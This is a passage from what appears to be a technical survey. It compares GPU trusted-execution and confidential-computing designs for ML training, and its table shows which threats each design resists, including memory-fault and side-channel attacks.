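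"Yes" means the design protects against both reading and tampering. Graviton, Goten and GINN use SGX enclaves, and their entries are based on early SGX chips, which protected memory against probes better than current servers do. The entries for Honeycomb and NVIDIA reflect TEE.fail because both rely on confidential virtual machines. Telekine avoids that attack by running the training program on the customer's own computer.

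The designs that let customers share a GPU do not address memory faults. A Rowhammer program reads only its own memory, so it would pass both Graviton's page-record checks and Honeycomb's validator. Whether it would flip any bits depends on the card. The GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor attacks all used NVIDIA cards, while Honeycomb ran on an AMD card.

| | Curious administrator | Compromised hypervisor | Other tenant | Person with a probe | Chip vendor |
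|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton | Yes | Yes, but timing is visible | Yes, except memory faults and side channels | Yes, if the GPU's package keeps probes out | No |
| HETEE | Yes | Yes, but total running time is visible | Yes | Yes, if the box resists tampering | No |
| Telekine | Yes, including timing | Yes, including timing | Only if the customer has the GPU to itself | Yes, if the GPU's package keeps probes out | No |
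| Goten | Yes, if the operators do not collude | Reading only | Reading only | Reading only | GPU maker only, and only against reading |
| GINN | No | Tampering only, with high probability | Tampering only, with high probability | Tampering only, with high probability | GPU maker only, and only against tampering |
| Honeycomb | Yes | Yes, but timing is visible | Yes, except memory faults and side channels | On PCIe, but not on CPU or GPU memory | No |
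| NVIDIA's confidential mode | Yes, unless the administrator can log in to the virtual machine | Yes, but some sizes and timing are visible | Yes, but nobody has tested the newest timing and memory attacks | On PCIe, but not on CPU memory or Hopper's NVLink | No |
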